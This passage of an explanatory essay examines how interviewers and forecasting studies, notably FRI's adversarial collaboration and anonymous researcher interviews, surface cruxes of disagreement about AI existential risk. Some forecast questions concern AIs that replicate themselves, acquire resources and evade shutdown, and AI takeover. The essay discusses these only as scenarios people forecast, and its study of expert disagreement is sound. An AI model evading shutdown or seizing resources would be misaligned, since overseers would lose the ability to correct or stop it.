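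The form of the original question also matters. Thomas and colleagues found that evasion was more common when questions had several parts. This correlation doesn't show that such questions cause evasion, but a guest who hears three questions can answer the easiest without seeming to avoid the others. That is roughly what happened when Patel asked Schulman both what OpenAI would be waiting for and what everyone else would be doing.

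### When a guest makes up an answer

A guest who has no answer can still make one up, especially when the interviewer assumes there is one. Asking "Is there a plan?" instead of "What's the plan?" leaves room for the guest to say no.

A question that presumes a problem can be useful when the guest knows of one but would rather not mention it. In 2018, Julia Minson and colleagues compared questions that presume a problem with questions that presume there is none and with general questions. People disclosed more unflattering information when the question presumed a problem, partly because it made the person asking seem assertive and well informed. This supports asking a company's safety researcher "Which of your tests do you trust least?" rather than "Are you happy with your tests?" But the people in the study had something to disclose. Such a question may push a guest who has never thought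 about the matter to invent an answer.

Some of Schulman's answers look improvised. He described his precautions as the sort of thing "you might want to do". Patel had spoken of the "potential energy" in a powerful AI that companies hold back, and a few minutes later Schulman used the same phrase to explain why he didn't want a long pause. He also listed testing, monitoring and layers of protection, as most people in the field would. A journalist could easily have reported these precautions as OpenAI's plan for AGI, though Schulman never said they were.

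Judging by the accountability experiment, a guest who makes up an answer on a popular podcast may defend it for years, and later hosts will take it for a considered view.

Hosts can guard against answers made up to satisfy them by asking whether the guest had thought about the question before, and by treating "no" as a good reply. They can also return to the subject later without reminding the guest of the earlier answer. Patel did something like this when he asked about human control an hour into the interview. Schulman again relied on agreement among the few companies that provide the most powerful models, which suggests that he already believed this and hadn't made it up for Patel.

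A guest who can review the interview before it is published can cut an improvised answer. The guest could also cut "I don't have a good answer to that," and listeners would then hear only about the precautions.

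## What structured studies of expert disagreement find

A podcast guest answers in public and on the spot, so a host can seldom tell whether the guest would say the same in private or after a week's thought. Researchers have also looked for the cruxes of AI risk without an audience, by paying experts to argue with one another for weeks, surveying them and interviewing them anonymously.

### Eight weeks of argument

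In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead, estimated risks to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments.

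FRI therefore ran a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration with 22 participants, in which people who disagree look together for the evidence that would settle the matter. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, some recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

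Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and suggest cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and asked follow-up questions, much as a host would with two opposing guests.

All participants forecast the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which FRI defined as extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments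 and the public had reacted to AI that spring.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Afterwards FRI asked everyone for each side's three best arguments, and the two groups' lists largely matched. For the sceptics' side, concerned participants wrote that extinction would need many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is very hard, and the sceptics gave the same arguments. This was a loose version of Caplan's test, since nobody tried to pass as an opponent, and a few participants complained that the other side had misread them. But it suggests that a host can draw out a fair statement of both sides' arguments and still not learn why the two sides disagree.

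### Scoring a crux

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For every question, they estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated each participant's implied probability of catastrophe if it did not.

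The main score, "value of information", is how much a person expects their uncertainty about catastrophe to fall if they learn the answer to a yes-or-no question. The uncertainty in a probability p is H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The score is the person's present uncertainty minus the average of what would remain after "yes" and after "no", weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Dividing the score by the present uncertainty gives a percentage, and 100% would mean that the answer removed all uncertainty about catastrophe.

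For example, Carla gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. She is 90% sure that warning signs will come first, and would put catastrophe at 5% if they come and 55% if they don't. Her uncertainty now is H(0.10) = 0.141. It would fall to 0.086 with the signs and rise to 0.299 without them, because 55% is close to even odds. On average, she would be left with 0.9 × 0.086 + 0.1 × 0.299 = 0.107. Learning whether the signs come would thus remove 0.034 on average, or about 24% of her uncertainty.

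Ana, who also gives catastrophe 10%, is only 60% sure of the signs and would move to 2% or 22% depending on the answer. Her score is 17%. The answer could make a difference of 50 points to Carla's estimate but only 20 to Ana's. FRI's score puts them closer together because Carla doubts she will get the answer that would change her estimate most. The size of the shift is more useful to a host who wants to know what a view rests on, while FRI's score is more useful for deciding which events to watch for. To keep the two measures distinct, FRI listed "red flags", which are unlikely events that would change minds a great deal.

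Real participants' cruxes scored much lower than Ana's or Carla's. In FRI's own illustration, someone who puts the risk at 20% thinks there is a 35% chance that AIs will learn to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if they did and lower it to 15.7% if they didn't. The question scores about 2% for her, similar to the best questions for the concerned group. When FRI picked each person's best question, the median score was still only 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

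### Which questions mattered

The table shows each group's median answers for six of the questions. FRI calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
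| The median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AIs can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
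| US growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The best question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the concerned, these people were five alignment researchers, including Christiano and Shah, and for the sceptics they were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected people who reason as they do to change their minds because of new evidence, and doubt that this was mere deference. The median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds. So if Shah told a host that he had halved his estimate, concerned listeners would probably treat this as important news, while most sceptics would want to know his reasons before giving it any weight. Hosts could ask guests whose change of mind would change their own, which none of the interviewers discussed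 so far seems to have done.

FRI used a second score, "value of discrimination", to find questions whose answers would bring opponents closer together. The best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AIs could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. FRI illustrated it with a sceptic called Blake, at 0.20%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%. If the evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. FRI combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of "yes", which makes the expected gap 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, only about one point smaller than before. FRI's own calculation, on a logarithmic scale, puts the reduction at about 5%.

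Blake and Yael would not meet in the middle. The question brings them closer mostly because Yael would worry less if years passed without a finding that AIs have the three abilities. One sceptic pointed out that AIs might have these abilities "only barely", and some concerned participants would feel safer after a "yes" because it would show that the tests worked.

Participants often disagreed about what an event would mean. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. It covered a longer period than the others and scored higher than any of them for the concerned group, which gave it a median chance of 43%, against 2% among the sceptics. But such growth would make ten of the 22 participants more worried about catastrophe and eight less worried, and would leave four unmoved. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AIs,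 and others that it would show how powerful the AIs had become. Patel pressed Karpathy hard on how fast the economy would grow, but never asked whether fast growth would make him more or less worried.

The answers about warning shots are a problem for anyone who relies on interviews, because they differed with the time participants had to think. FRI asked about two separate events by 2030 in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people. With about ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. With about an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than the median if it didn't happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Eleven people are too few to tell which figure is nearer their real view, but an interview guest has less than ten minutes to answer a question. The answers also suggest that Ana and Ben could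 agree that warnings will come and still disagree about whether to feel relieved.

### Why the gap stayed open

Part of the reason is that a sceptic's expected change of mind must be small, whatever the question. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would push the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%.

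The two groups' views on AI were also closer than their headline estimates. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the concerned gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this long-run worry among sceptics. The groups differed greatly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software.

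The two groups also disagreed, more fundamentally, about evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Besiroglu had described much the same divide to Patel when he said that he and Kokotajlo disagreed about "the power of reason". A forecast with a set date can't settle this directly, because each side would interpret the result differently.

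The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The tournament's superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but this may do little to change the sceptics' view of risk, since in the 2023 study the median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems and 0.10% if it didn't.

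FRI has since surveyed technical and non-technical experts about AI progress. One critic objected that a question about progress by 2030 made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid, with no way to reject all three. Hosts who offer an evasive guest a choice between two answers may likewise leave out the guest's actual view.

### Surveys and anonymous interviews

The people in FRI's study had already thought about AI risk. Vael Gates wanted to know what ordinary machine learning researchers thought, and interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and the other five on recommendation. Gates emailed strangers, paid them and followed a rough script. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which released the first 11 transcripts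 without names.

Gates presented arguments for AI risk to the researchers and recorded their objections. Podcast hosts usually start from the guest's view, but Gates gave everyone a similar case to answer so the team could tag and count common responses. This makes it easier to see which steps many researchers reject. It is harder to tell whether a researcher would become worried if their objection failed, because someone hearing an argument for the first time may give the first reply that comes to mind.

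Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned about AI risk.

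Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains the views of many researchers who have never thought about AI risk, but of few well-known sceptics. FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views. People may also read the arguments because they are already worried, rather than become worried by reading them. Podcasts are a poor place to learn how much unfamiliarity matters, because hosts invite people who have something to say about AI risk.

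Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted the anonymous interviews closest in subject to the podcasts, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who had previously worked at one, and nine academics. Participants could review their quotes before publication. Two earlier studies interviewed eight and five researchers, mostly about what would slow the automation of research.

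Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how clear the path to it was. Most of those at the companies thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and usually thought the ideas would be harder for AIs. Two of them said AIs could already produce plenty of ideas, and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

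The sample leans towards people willing to discuss the topic, since 86% of those invited did not take part, and ten participants came through the researchers' contacts and referrals. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted some participants' positions, so a figure such as 20 out of 25 is less exact than it looks.

### What the podcasts catch and miss

Several cruxes appear in both settings. Patel's guests argued about whether AIs would acquire research taste and whether scarce computing power would hold them back, and computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues. Christiano separated AI takeover from human extinction, and FRI's sceptics similarly insisted that killing everyone is harder than killing most people. Another shared crux is how much weight to give long theoretical arguments.

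*Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a computational method for extracting the main arguments of optimists and pessimists from interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast and finding where they diverge. As in FRI's study, the disagreements were mainly about causes and forecasts rather than moral values. The paper claims to identify many of the same points of disagreement without months of work by the experts themselves. But knowing both sides' arguments, as FRI's participants did, does not reveal how much any one person's estimate would change if an argument failed, so someone has to ask that person.

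Anonymity seems to help with questions about colleagues and employers. An academic told Field and colleagues that bringing up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged such discussions, but more sceptical participants said that companies have investors to impress. If the academic and the sceptics are both right, some academics overstate their doubt and some company researchers overstate their confidence, and a host who interviews only one side is unlikely to notice. Of the 20 participants who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep AIs that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. An employee can more easily predict internal use when nobody knows which company they mean. Still, nobody appears to have interviewed the same researchers both publicly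 and anonymously, so some of these differences may come from who took part.

Other cruxes depended on a host who could follow up. Schulman gave his condition for ending a pause only after Patel had asked for it several times, and Christiano expressed doubts about his own 40% when asked how his numbers fitted together. Field and colleagues had 14 main questions to get through in 40 to 60 minutes, which left three or four minutes for each. They still asked what would change people's minds and got some good answers, such as an AI that writes 10,000 lines of correct code, or one that invents a new training method and shows that it works on a large model. Their paper lists these milestones but doesn't give anyone's probabilities before and after each one.

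A host can also reword a question until it fits the guest's worry, but a forecasting study can't change its questions once people have started to answer. Both groups in FRI's study thought instrumental convergence mattered. Yet when FRI asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030, the question scored zero, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. A forecaster whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw the same difficulty with "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a response from governments or companies. He said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is supposed to mark. Making a claim easier to check can make the guest's conclusion depend on it less.

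### Interviews by language models

Language models could combine some of these strengths, because they can interview many people at once and still react to each answer. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses its model Claude to plan and conduct interviews and help analyse the transcripts. In its first large trial, the tool interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. Gates's project, which was large for interviews with AI researchers, had 97 participants. At the scale of Anthropic's trial, one could ask everyone who publishes at a conference what would change their mind about AI risk, including researchers too little known to be invited on podcasts.

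More interviews may not mean better follow-up questions. People can describe how they use AI at work without much pressing, but to find a crux, the interviewer has to notice what a fluent answer leaves out. No published comparison seems to show that a model does this as well as a host who has read the guest's papers. A study could test this by having a model and a host like Filan each interview the same researchers, with the model going first for half of them. Readers who didn't know whether the model or the host had conducted each interview could count the claims that pass the dependence, opponent and evidence tests.

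*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) examines whether models can predict forecasters' cruxes. One of its prompts tells the model to break a question into four to eight sub-questions and decide whether reasonable forecasters would disagree about each. The disputed ones count as cruxes, and those that would shift the estimate most take priority. A host could use such a list to prepare, but a model that followed the prompt literally would miss some of the cruxes FRI found. Both of FRI's groups gave a 5% chance to an accepted theoretical solution to alignment, but they disagreed about what it would mean. It would cut the median concerned estimate to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged.

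Who runs the model may also matter, since researchers at a rival company might not want to tell Anthropic's model which finding would make them advise their employer to stop.
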